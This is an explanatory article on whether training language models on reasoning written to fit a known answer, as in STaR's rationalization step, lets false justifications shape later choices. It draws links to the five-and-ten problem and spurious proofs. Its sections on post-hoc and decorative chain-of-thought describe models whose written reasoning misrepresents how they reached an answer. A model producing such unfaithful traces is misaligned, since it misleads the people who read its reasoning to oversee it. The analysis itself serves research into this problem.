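# Whether Training on Reasoning Written to Fit a Known Answer Lets Justifications Drive Later Choices

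## Answers, justifications and the training that links them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Since late 2024, many of the strongest models have been reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes at great length, before answering. Lambert's textbook on this later stage of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links a large jump in performance to these models and to the extra computing they use while answering.

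Developers commonly train a model's reasoning in one of two ways. In the first, the developer starts with the correct answer, has a model write reasoning that leads to it, and then trains a model on that reasoning as if its writer had not known the answer. In the second, the model reasons freely and is rewarded when its final answer is right. Both methods raise accuracy in many settings, but with either one, a reason made up to support one answer might stay with the model, help produce the next answer, and go uncorrected because of the answer it produced.

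### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training on ordinary writing also uses next-token prediction. In the standard formula, given in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize the sum of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}; θ), where x_t is the token at position t. When the model generates text, each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model itself wrote.

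A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes before its final answer. When the model reaches the answer, the trace is part of the text it is continuing. Write x for the question, r for the trace and y for the answer, and the probability of the whole response splits in two:

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The reasoning can affect the answer through the second factor, p(y | x, r), because a different r may give a different y. But if the question alone is enough to settle the answer, this probability may hardly change from one trace to another, and the model would give the same answer after good reasoning, bad reasoning or a row of dots.

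A model that writes one token at a time can still settle on an ending early. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers found the concept "rabbit" already active before the second line began, and the line ended in that word. When they suppressed the concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A final answer can presumably shape the argument leading up to it, as the rhyme word shaped the line.

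Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the model's answer is already determined before the trace starts. They tested five small models on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each pairing of model and task, they took 50 correct responses and altered the reasoning. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings. Replacing it with a misleading argument for the opposite answer had a much larger effect, and on questions about anachronisms it flipped over half of every model's answers. So a model that doesn't need its reasoning to reach an answer can still be swayed by a misleading argument put in its place.

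These questions were easy, and the largest model had nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even in this setting, the results varied by task. On logical deduction, writing out the reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the reasoning evidently helped it reach some of its answers.

### Training on examples and training on rewards

Fine-tuning on example texts, also known as supervised fine-tuning, continues the token-by-token training with a smaller set of chosen examples. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook, describes it as the stage that teaches form. For a reasoning model each example is a question, a trace and an answer, and training raises the quantity

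log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r)

The first term rewards the model for writing such a trace from the question alone, and the second rewards it for giving this answer after this trace. Neither term depends on how the trace was produced, so the sum is computed the same way for an answer-blind trace, written from the question alone, and an answer-conditioned trace, written with the correct answer in view.

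The writer of an answer-conditioned trace starts with the answer and finds reasons for it, but the model is trained to produce the reasons from the question and then the answer from the reasons. The justification therefore takes the place of a derivation, and the second term of the sum pushes the model to treat it as one. How strong that push is in practice depends on whether the model could already have predicted the answer without the trace.

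Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the form now most common in reasoning work, a program scores the responses by running unit tests on code or checking for an exact match with an answer key, which is a set of correct answers supplied from outside the model. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company's researchers rewarded correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", apart from a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. A fixed template placed the reasoning before the answer. The researchers sampled sixteen responses to each question, and training made those that scored above their group's average more probable, including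 the reasoning traces in them.

Either route can therefore train the model on justifications. Fine-tuning on answer-conditioned traces always does, because those traces are written to fit a known answer. An outcome reward does so only if the model happens to write a bad or backward argument before a right answer.

### When an excuse becomes a reason

People do something similar. A commuter who is new to a city takes the bus one morning because it comes first. When a colleague asks why she did not take the train, she says the trains are always late, though she has no idea whether they are. A month later she moves to a district where a bus stop and a station are equally near. She remembers that the trains are always late and takes the bus, this time because of the excuse she gave her colleague.

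Psychologists have deliberately produced the effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people rate their agreement with twelve political statements on a tablet. The software then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read their supposed answers back to the experimenter, while the other half also had to explain them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers without correcting them, and their later ratings moved towards the answers they had accepted. A few minutes later, explaining an accepted answer had added nearly 10 points to this shift on a 100-point scale. After a week the effect had shrunk, but ratings for 41% of the accepted items were still on the opposite side of the midline from the person's original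 answer, compared with 12% for unaltered items. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

These are attitudes, not choices, but Strandberg and colleagues cite similar experiments in which later choices also shifted. The effect does not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used pictures of faces, preferences shifted at first, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the shift was gone a week later. These findings also don't automatically apply to language models. Unlike the commuter, who remembers her excuse, a model has only what training has left in its parameters and the text in its context.

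### Three links

Three things have to happen for a model to end up like the commuter, basing new choices on an excuse that is never tested.

1. A justification written because of an answer becomes training text.
2. The trained model writes reasoning of that kind before it answers, and the answer depends on it.
3. The resulting choice makes the justification true, or prevents any test of it.

The first of these almost certainly occurs. It has been a published technique since Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on hinted reasoning "as if it had come up with the rationale without any hint". (A rationale is a trace viewed as the reasons for one particular answer.) *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls showing the answer a common fix for problems on which ordinary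 sampling fails. The practice continues in *TraceForge* (2026), where researchers used 10,000 conversations to train a generator solely to write traces that end at a supplied answer.

The second link contains two claims that need separate evidence, because the first could easily be true of a model without the second. The first claim is that the trained model learns the style of the justifications. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on answer-conditioned traces does state its answer early more often, even when it isn't given the answer. The second claim is that the model's answers then depend on what it writes. Researchers measure this as causal importance, which is how much the final answer changes when someone cuts short, removes or alters the trace.

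The commuter shows both versions of the third link. If she buys a yearly bus pass because she believes the bus is cheaper, it does become cheaper for her. If she merely stays off the trains, she never finds out whether they run on time. Decision theorists study a pure form of this in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent's false belief about an option keeps the agent from taking it.

Suppose one of the links fails, as in this invented example. A model is asked whether 17 is prime, is given the answer "yes", and writes that 17 is odd and therefore prime. The answer is right, so the trace passes a correctness filter, which keeps a trace for training only if its final answer is right. The developer fine-tunes the model on this trace and then asks it whether 15 is prime.

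If the model's answers do not depend on its traces, it may write that odd numbers are prime and still answer, correctly, that 15 is not. The false reason is then decorative. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a reasoning step "decorative" when altering it barely changes the model's confidence in its final answer. By its measure, over 30% of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 writes on a standard set of mathematics problems are decorative. Such steps can mislead a person who reads the trace to learn how the model works, but they cannot make the justification for one choice affect the next.

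If the answer does depend on the trace, the model answers that 15 is prime, and a check against the answer key exposes the mistake. The correctness filter then drops the new trace, or the outcome reward gives it no credit. The model is wrong for a while, but no loop forms, because reasoning that works for both numbers gradually replaces the false rule.

When the first two links are in place and the third is missing, training on justifications may even be a good way to learn. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, makes this case for people. (He uses "rationalization" in the everyday sense of inventing reasons for what one has already done; in STaR it means the step that supplies the answer as a hint.) An infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, with no belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, that belief is an invented reason,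 since it didn't cause the movement. But it is true and worth keeping, because the instinct was already a response to the danger. Cushman also describes how this can go wrong. Someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen walks into the living room by mistake, then adds a false belief to the mistaken action by deciding that the cookies must be in the living room.

The infant and the cookie-seeker differ in whether the original act carried any information. An answer from a key carries some, and a model working backwards from it may find the method that really produces it. Zelikman and colleagues reported that adding such backward-written rationales made their training faster and its results better. But a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning given for it is sound, as in "17 is odd and therefore prime". Sorting good reasons from bad requires testing them on further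 questions with known answers.

Some choices never get those further checks. For example, a coding model might have to choose between two software libraries, and its trained reasoning might include the false claim that the second is slow. It picks the first, the program passes its tests, and the model is rewarded. Nobody runs the program with the second library, so nothing contradicts the claim, and the next round of training makes the same reasoning slightly more likely. Mathematics problems, which much of the research relies on, are poorly suited to studying this, because any answer the model could give can be checked against the key.

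## The five-and-ten problem: a false belief that protects itself

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. But suppose the agent is a computer program that can read its own code and prove theorems about what that code will do. Some reasonable-looking ways of choosing then lead it to take the $5, because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing".

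Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It uses the five-and-ten problem to show why such an agent has trouble comparing its options. The agent has to consider what would happen if it took each bill, but it will take only one, and if it knows its own program well enough, it may be able to work out which. Taking the other bill is then logically impossible, so it has a probability of zero. Ordinary probability theory can't give the expected payoff of that action, because the calculation requires dividing by the action's probability.

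### The agent's rule

The example in *Embedded Agency* has two short programs. The universe, U, returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent, A, has the full text of both programs, including its own. It spends a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If time runs out first, it takes the 10.

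This looks safe, because the agent gives up the larger bill only on a proof that the smaller one pays more. The trouble comes from the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0:

P: if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0.

The arrow in the agent's sentences is the "if" of formal logic. A sentence "if a, then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. So when a is false, the sentence is true whatever b is, and logicians call it vacuously true. "If 15 is prime, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true in this sense.

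### Löb's theorem and the proof of P

The rest of the argument depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns systems of formal proof such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □p for "p has a proof in the system" and ⊢ p for the fact that the system proves p. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem, for any sentence p:

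if ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p

In words, if the system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can prove p. The condition seems too weak to support this conclusion, since anyone who trusts the system would accept it for every p. But if the system could prove "if there is a proof that 15 is prime, then 15 is prime", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 15 is prime, which is false. A system that proves only truths can therefore prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it can already prove p.

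For the agent's sentence P, the system can prove the condition:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search is long enough to reach.
2. The agent finds that proof, or another one with x greater than y, and takes the 5.
3. The universe returns 5, so "if I take the 5, I get 5" is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is vacuously true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true. In symbols, □P → P.
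6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the proof system can go through them as well. It follows that ⊢ (□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P.

Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning contains no logical mistake. The system also proves "if I take the 10, I get 10", which follows from the universe's program. The two sentences about the 10 don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. The agent's mistake is to use P, which is true as a sentence of logic, as an estimate of how much it would have got by taking the 10. That estimate is off by ten dollars.

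*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. It calls the wider failure, which also affects agents that don't use proofs, a spurious counterfactual. (A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different.) The relevant kind here is an underestimate of an option's value that persists because it keeps the agent from choosing that option.

### Valid proofs from a biased search

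*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that its example is slightly contrived, because the agent's rule treats the two bills differently. An agent that looked for any proof about its payoffs, starting with the shortest, would soon find a proof of the actual payoffs and take the $10.

An earlier construction shows how little protection this gives. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012), describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program, Q. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, judges an action by what follows from the agent's program choosing it, logically as well as causally.) Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent acts on a proof from Q only after checking that it validly proves some action is best.

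Q searches for a proof of a sentence, X: if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. If X has a proof, Q finds it and gives it to the agent, which then takes action 1. That makes X true, with the second half vacuously true because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets 5. Checking the proof doesn't prevent this, because every line is correct.

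Vladimir Nesov commented under cousin_it's post that Q's fault is skipping the natural proofs until it finds the preferred one, whereas an ordinary search accepts any proof it finds. He called this "motivated skepticism".

The bias can arise unintentionally. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to the branch of the universe that pays 10. This lengthens the honest proof, which must include the calculation, but leaves the spurious proof about the same length, since it doesn't involve that branch. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one first. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose the right action for a spurious reason, and its payoff would not reveal the error.

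The problem arises only for agents that compare options. In a 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein contrasts them with an agent that only needs a proof that its action reaches some goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. Any such proof concerns the action the agent actually takes, so it can't be vacuous. But the problem returns for another agent in the note, which gives up its fallback option only for something provably better. This is a sensible design for a machine that can't examine everything. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is of this type, with the $10 as its fallback.

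### Agents with limited computation

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. The spurious proof might have been a curiosity of agents with unlimited time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that it isn't. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a sentence about a program whose search limit is k. In outline, Critch proved:

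if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k)

Here f can be any computable function that grows fast enough. For proof systems that can check their own proofs efficiently, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. The length of the proof of p(k) grows only with the number of digits in k, so the proof fits within any large enough search limit. If p(k) is the sentence P for an agent with search limit k, then every agent whose limit is above the threshold takes the $5. An agent with a lower limit may run out of time and take the $10.

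A proof that makes itself true isn't necessarily harmful. Critch's own example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch considered a program, FairBot, that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the limit on their proof search is large enough, so both do better than if they had defected. This result is surprising because the two programs seem bound to wait for each other until time runs out. All of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it.

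Even specialists can easily miss the trap. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell discussed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and stated that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that the program defects against every opponent if its proof-search limit is large enough, and checked the result in the proof language Lean. If the program finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the sentence true whatever the opponent does.

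It is less clear how large the limit has to be. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of p can be than the proof of □p → p. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness". He also suspected that something similar could appear outside formal logic, even in neural networks built for abstract reasoning, but gave no formal argument.

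### Losing the feedback

*Embedded Agency* describes a general pattern, not limited to proofs, in which an agent wrongly judges an action to be poor and therefore doesn't take it. Depending on how the agent reasons, avoiding the action may remove the feedback that would have corrected the judgment, or it may help make the judgment "true", as in the proof of P.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example of lost feedback. A logical inductor estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running an imaginary betting market, in which the traders are programs and the prices serve as probabilities. Garrabrant's agent uses this market to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, taking the one with the higher expected payoff. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5, and less than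 5 if it takes the $10. The second bet is wrong, but the market cancels it if the agent doesn't take the $10. The trader has enough money to set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses no money because its first bet was right and its second was cancelled, so it can make the same bets in the next round.

This shows that a logical inductor can fail this way, but it doesn't show that a typical one would. A reply under the post compares the method to worst-case analysis. Another reply points out that a market would get this example right if it kept its prices logically consistent and gave every proved statement a probability of 1.

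The page *5 and 10*, on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal version of the problem. An agent supposes it will take the $5 and reasons that, since it always tries to get the most money, $5 must be more than $10. The agent treats its own good judgment as evidence about which amount is larger. People can reason the same way about past decisions when they assume they must have had a good reason for them.

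### Forcing the agent to explore

*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent's uncertainty about what it will do, which every real agent has, often isn't enough on its own to solve the problem. For example, an agent might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It correctly predicts that going right would end badly, because it would be malfunctioning at the time, but if it keeps left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right path.

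A stronger remedy is forced exploration, or epsilon-exploration, in which the agent has some small probability ε of taking an action regardless of its beliefs about that action. In the betting market, the agent then sometimes takes the $10, so the wrong bet is settled and the trader loses money. Garrabrant reports that the exploring agent eventually takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it might then treat those rounds as a special case and apply nothing it learned from them to its ordinary choices.

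Proof-based agents have a counterpart, the "chicken rule". Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general idea as a willingness to defy proofs about one's own choice. The rule blocks the spurious proof because "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" together imply that the agent doesn't take the 10. A proof of P would therefore lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the agent's first search were long enough to find that second proof, the agent would take the 10 and make a theorem of its own system false. This is impossible if the system proves only truths.

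An agent that explores while making many decisions will sooner or later try a disastrous action. Exploration can also give the wrong answer, as *Embedded Agency* shows with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would never steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may dismiss it as a one-off, so stealing looks profitable in the data from exploration. If stealing were the applicant's regular practice, the interviewer would foresee it and the applicant would lose the job. Exploration measures the results of acting out of character, which can differ from the results of acting the same way regularly.

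In the five-and-ten problem, nobody is predicting the agent, so the difference doesn't arise and exploration works. Exploration fails where other people or programs respond to what they expect the agent to do.

### Which "if"?

A common objection is that the problem comes from confusing two meanings of "if". When people ask what would happen if they took the $10, they imagine taking it and work out the result, rather than asking whether a sentence of formal logic is vacuously true. On this view, the agent's designers used the logical "if" where they needed a counterfactual one, and most other designs would avoid the problem. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes a related point by reducing the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is plainly a bad rule.

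The obvious replacement is a causal "if". The agent treats its action as set from outside, cuts the action's links to whatever led to it, and calculates what follows. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that it fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A causal reasoner takes the other program's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. The two programs can't choose differently, so the comparison relies on outcomes that can never occur. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge, though, that many decision theorists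 think defecting is rational even against a copy.

Those who reject defection need a way to reason about a program producing an output that it logically cannot produce. Standard logic allows any conclusion from a contradiction, so it can't tell a sensible answer from an absurd one. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no suitable formal method, but they describe a proof-based agent that avoids the trap when reasoning about itself. It considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the one being considered. For this agent, vacuous truth makes an untaken action look too good instead of too bad. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to take that action, contradicting the proof, or find another with the same result. However, the design needs an imaginary device that can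 tell whether a proof exists, and the agent can misjudge the options open to a different program.

Garrabrant's betting market answers the objection more directly because it uses conditional bets instead of a logical "if". The market never settles the wrong bet on the $10, so that bet isn't even vacuously true. The objection therefore explains why the proof of P works, but a false estimate can last without such a proof.

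*Embedded Agency* presents the problem as a sign that nobody yet knows how to define the consequences of an action for an agent that can reason about itself. The problem is not a prediction that intelligent machines will choose $5 over $10. People easily choose the $10, even when they have odd beliefs about taking the $5. Someone sure of taking the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, and would still take the $10. The odd belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option.

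Four features of the problem keep the false belief in place, and researchers can look for each of them separately in other systems, including trained language models:

1. **The belief is about an option the agent does not take.** The agent is right about the $5 and wrong about the $10.
2. **The belief causes the choice.** Without the proof of P, the agent would take the $10 by default.
3. **The choice makes the belief true or prevents any test of it.** Leaving the $10 makes P true in the logical sense, and in the betting market it cancels the bet that would have exposed the error.
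4. **Further thought does not correct it.** A longer search only makes the agent more certain to find the spurious proof.

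## How STaR places a justification before the answer

The agent in the five-and-ten problem gets its false belief from a valid proof. A language model could get a false belief from its training text, and STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") is a clear example of a training method that adds justifications to that text. Zelikman and colleagues designed it in 2022 because written reasoning was scarce. Large collections of questions with correct answers were easy to find, but people had to write the reasoning by hand. STaR starts with as few as ten handwritten rationales and has the model write the rest.

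### One round of the algorithm

The method needs a pretrained model M, a large set of questions with an answer key, and the handwritten examples, which go in front of each question so that the model copies their format. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question, without seeing the key. In the first round the current model is M itself.
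2. The correctness filter keeps the attempts whose answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale and answer. This is the step called rationalization.
4. The filter keeps the new attempts that end on the correct answer.
5. The program deletes the hint, leaving the original question followed by the new rationale and the answer.
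6. A fresh copy of M trains on everything kept in steps 2 and 4, and becomes the current model for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Restarting training from M each round limits overfitting, but earlier rounds still influence later ones because the model from one round generates the training text for the next.

Without step 3, the process stalls because questions that the model always gets wrong never enter the training set, so it learns nothing from them. Zelikman and colleagues also tried to fix this by making the model's choice of tokens more random and collecting more attempts. This produced more answers that were correct but had incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the written working drifted into nonsense.

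### The grocery cart

One of the handwritten examples is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. In the version for step 3, "CORRECT" appears in brackets after "grocery cart". The rationale below it is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, that a grocery cart makes the most sense, and that the answer is therefore grocery cart.

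The step 1 version omits the marker but has the same rationale, word for word. The examples therefore show the model that a hint should not change how a rationale reads. A model that follows them will write as if it had worked out the answer, even when it was given the answer.

Suppose the model first chose "fruit market" for a question like this one and then tried again with the hint. The model wrote its new rationale because of the correct answer in the hint, but in the training text the rationale comes first and the answer follows from it. Step 5 removes the hint, so the text has the same form as an attempt from step 1.

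Deleting the hint from the prompt doesn't always remove it from the rationale. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) used rationales written with the known diagnosis in view, and some contained phrases like "wait—the ground truth says X, but...". A model trained on the unfiltered rationales corrected itself 0.83 times per response on average, compared with 0.15 when the contaminated rationales were filtered out.

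### Two sources of rationales

Steps 2 and 4 apply the same filter, but they select very different things. As before, let x be the question, r the rationale and y the correct answer. Without a hint, the model writes r with probability p(r | x) and then reaches the correct answer with probability p(y | x, r). The filter keeps the attempt only if both happen, so the share of r among the kept attempts is

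p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the model's overall success rate on the question. This is Bayes' rule, and statisticians call the left-hand side the posterior. Dividing by p(r | x) shows how much the filter changes the share of each rationale:

p(r | x, y) / p(r | x) = p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

A rationale gains share if it leads to the correct answer more often than the model's average, and loses share if it does so less often. The filter checks nothing except the answer, yet it favours reasons that help to produce it. (The formula assumes that the model samples rationales at random. STaR always takes the most probable next token, so it gets one rationale per question, and the selection happens across questions.)

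A hinted model writes its rationales from another distribution, q(r | x, y). Let c(r) be the chance that it ends on the correct answer after writing r, with the hint still in the prompt. The share of r among the kept attempts is then proportional to

q(r | x, y) · c(r)

The hinted model can easily copy the answer from its prompt, so c(r) may be close to 1 whether the rationale is good or bad. The filter would then keep almost every rationale the model writes.

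Zelikman and colleagues include a sample of rationalizations that their model wrote before any fine-tuning. In one, the question is where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, and the hint is "center of town". The rationale states that the capital city, which was one of the wrong options, is the location of the capital of a state, and then concludes that the answer is the center of town. It passes the filter because its final answer is correct.

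In their discussion, Zelikman and colleagues write the hinted distribution as p(r | x, y), the same expression as the posterior. The two would be equal if the model responded to a hint exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But a hint is only extra text in the prompt, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to it that way.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two ways of responding to a certain kind of question. A tenth of its rationales are derivations, which lead to the correct answer 90% of the time. The rest are empty, along the lines of "the answer must be something that fits the question", and they lead to the correct answer 20% of the time, the rate for guessing among five options. Suppose also that a hint doesn't change this mix, and that the hinted model always ends on the hint. For 1,000 attempts of each kind, the numbers are:

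| | Derivations | Empty rationales | Share of derivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a hint | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Kept by the filter | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Written with a hint | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Kept by the filter | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the fine-tuned model reproduces the mix in its training data, the difference grows with each round. Answer-blind filtering multiplies the odds of a derivation by 4.5 (0.9/0.2) each time, so the share of derivations rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%. With hinted rationales alone, the share stays at 10%.

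STaR combines the two. Out of 1,000 such questions, the model answers 270 correctly and retries the other 730 with a hint, which adds 73 derivations and 657 empty rationales. The retries expand the training set from 270 rationales to 1,000, one for every question, but only 163 of them are derivations, about half the earlier share.

This result depends heavily on how often the hinted model writes derivations. If seeing the answer led it to write them half the time, the hinted set would be 50% derivations, compared with 33% from answer-blind filtering. The filter would pass everything in that case too, so the number of rationales it keeps doesn't show whether the hint helped. A better test is to remove the hint and measure how often the model reaches the correct answer from each rationale. In the original example, filtering this way would keep 90 of the 100 hinted derivations and 180 of the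 900 empty rationales, bringing the share of derivations back to 33%.

Even answer-blind filtering lets through many bad rationales, including 180 of the 270 in the example. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often this happens on school-level mathematics problems where every trace can be checked for validity. The share of the model's correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from only 0.5% at a reasoning depth of 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

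### What the hint added in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday life, and GSM8K consists of word problems from school mathematics. The accuracies were:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
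| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

With rationalization, GPT-J came close to the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger, reached on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. Most of the improvement came from training on justifications the model wrote without seeing the answer. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 held-out development questions. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points, or eight of 1,319 questions, and that run also had ten extra rounds of training. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider the GSM8K gain substantial.

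Hinted rationales made up only about a tenth of the final training data on CommonsenseQA and less than 2% on GSM8K. In these small amounts, they did no visible harm to accuracy and may have helped. The results are therefore weak evidence about training mainly on such rationales.

Hints made a clearer difference to how fast the model learned addition. With them, it learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without written working.

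Addition is also a task where the filter still partly works when the model has a hint. The working builds up the answer digit by digit, so a mistake in it usually produces a wrong answer. Zelikman and colleagues report that this also held, less strongly, for hinted attempts. In the notation above, c(r) was lower for bad working than for good. On CommonsenseQA, the last line doesn't have to follow from the lines before it.

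The CommonsenseQA rationales had several recurring faults, all in attempts with correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues call the main one "question implies answer". Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was increased knowledge. In a more extreme case, the model was asked what small thing happened to a singer who caught his foot on a wire. It wrote that the answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, and then chose "stumble".

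Hints can't be the only cause of this, because before fine-tuning the model's hinted rationales seemed about as good as its unhinted ones. But hints did cause one fault. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted prompts in the training data to keep the model good at using hints, and it learned that the final answer always matched the hint. For example, one question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model's rationale supported the airport, where people wait for flights, but its final answer was "train station", which was the answer in the key.

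### The case for working backwards

Zelikman and colleagues had good reasons to try hints. They suggest that the hinted distribution "may be a better search space for rationales". A known answer can help a model work backward to a solution or judge whether each step makes the conclusion more likely, as people often do when they know a result and are looking for a proof. Hints also add difficult questions that would otherwise be missing from the training data, with much less computation than sampling until an attempt succeeds.

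*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It starts from the observation that people explaining a known answer leave out their false starts. Let L(r) be the chance that rationale r leads to the correct answer, and S(r) a score for its overall usefulness. If L and S are not negatively correlated across the rationales a model writes from the question alone, then the average score under the posterior is at least as high as it was before. The reason is a short identity:

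average S under the posterior = average S before + Cov(L, S) / average L

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. In the worked example, S is 1 for a derivation and 0 for an empty rationale. The average of S starts at 0.10, the covariance is 0.063 and the average of L is 0.27, so the new average of S is 0.10 + 0.063/0.27, or 0.33, as in the table.

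The argument is sound for the posterior. It supports hints only to the extent that a hinted model samples from something like the posterior, and the proposition doesn't show that it does.

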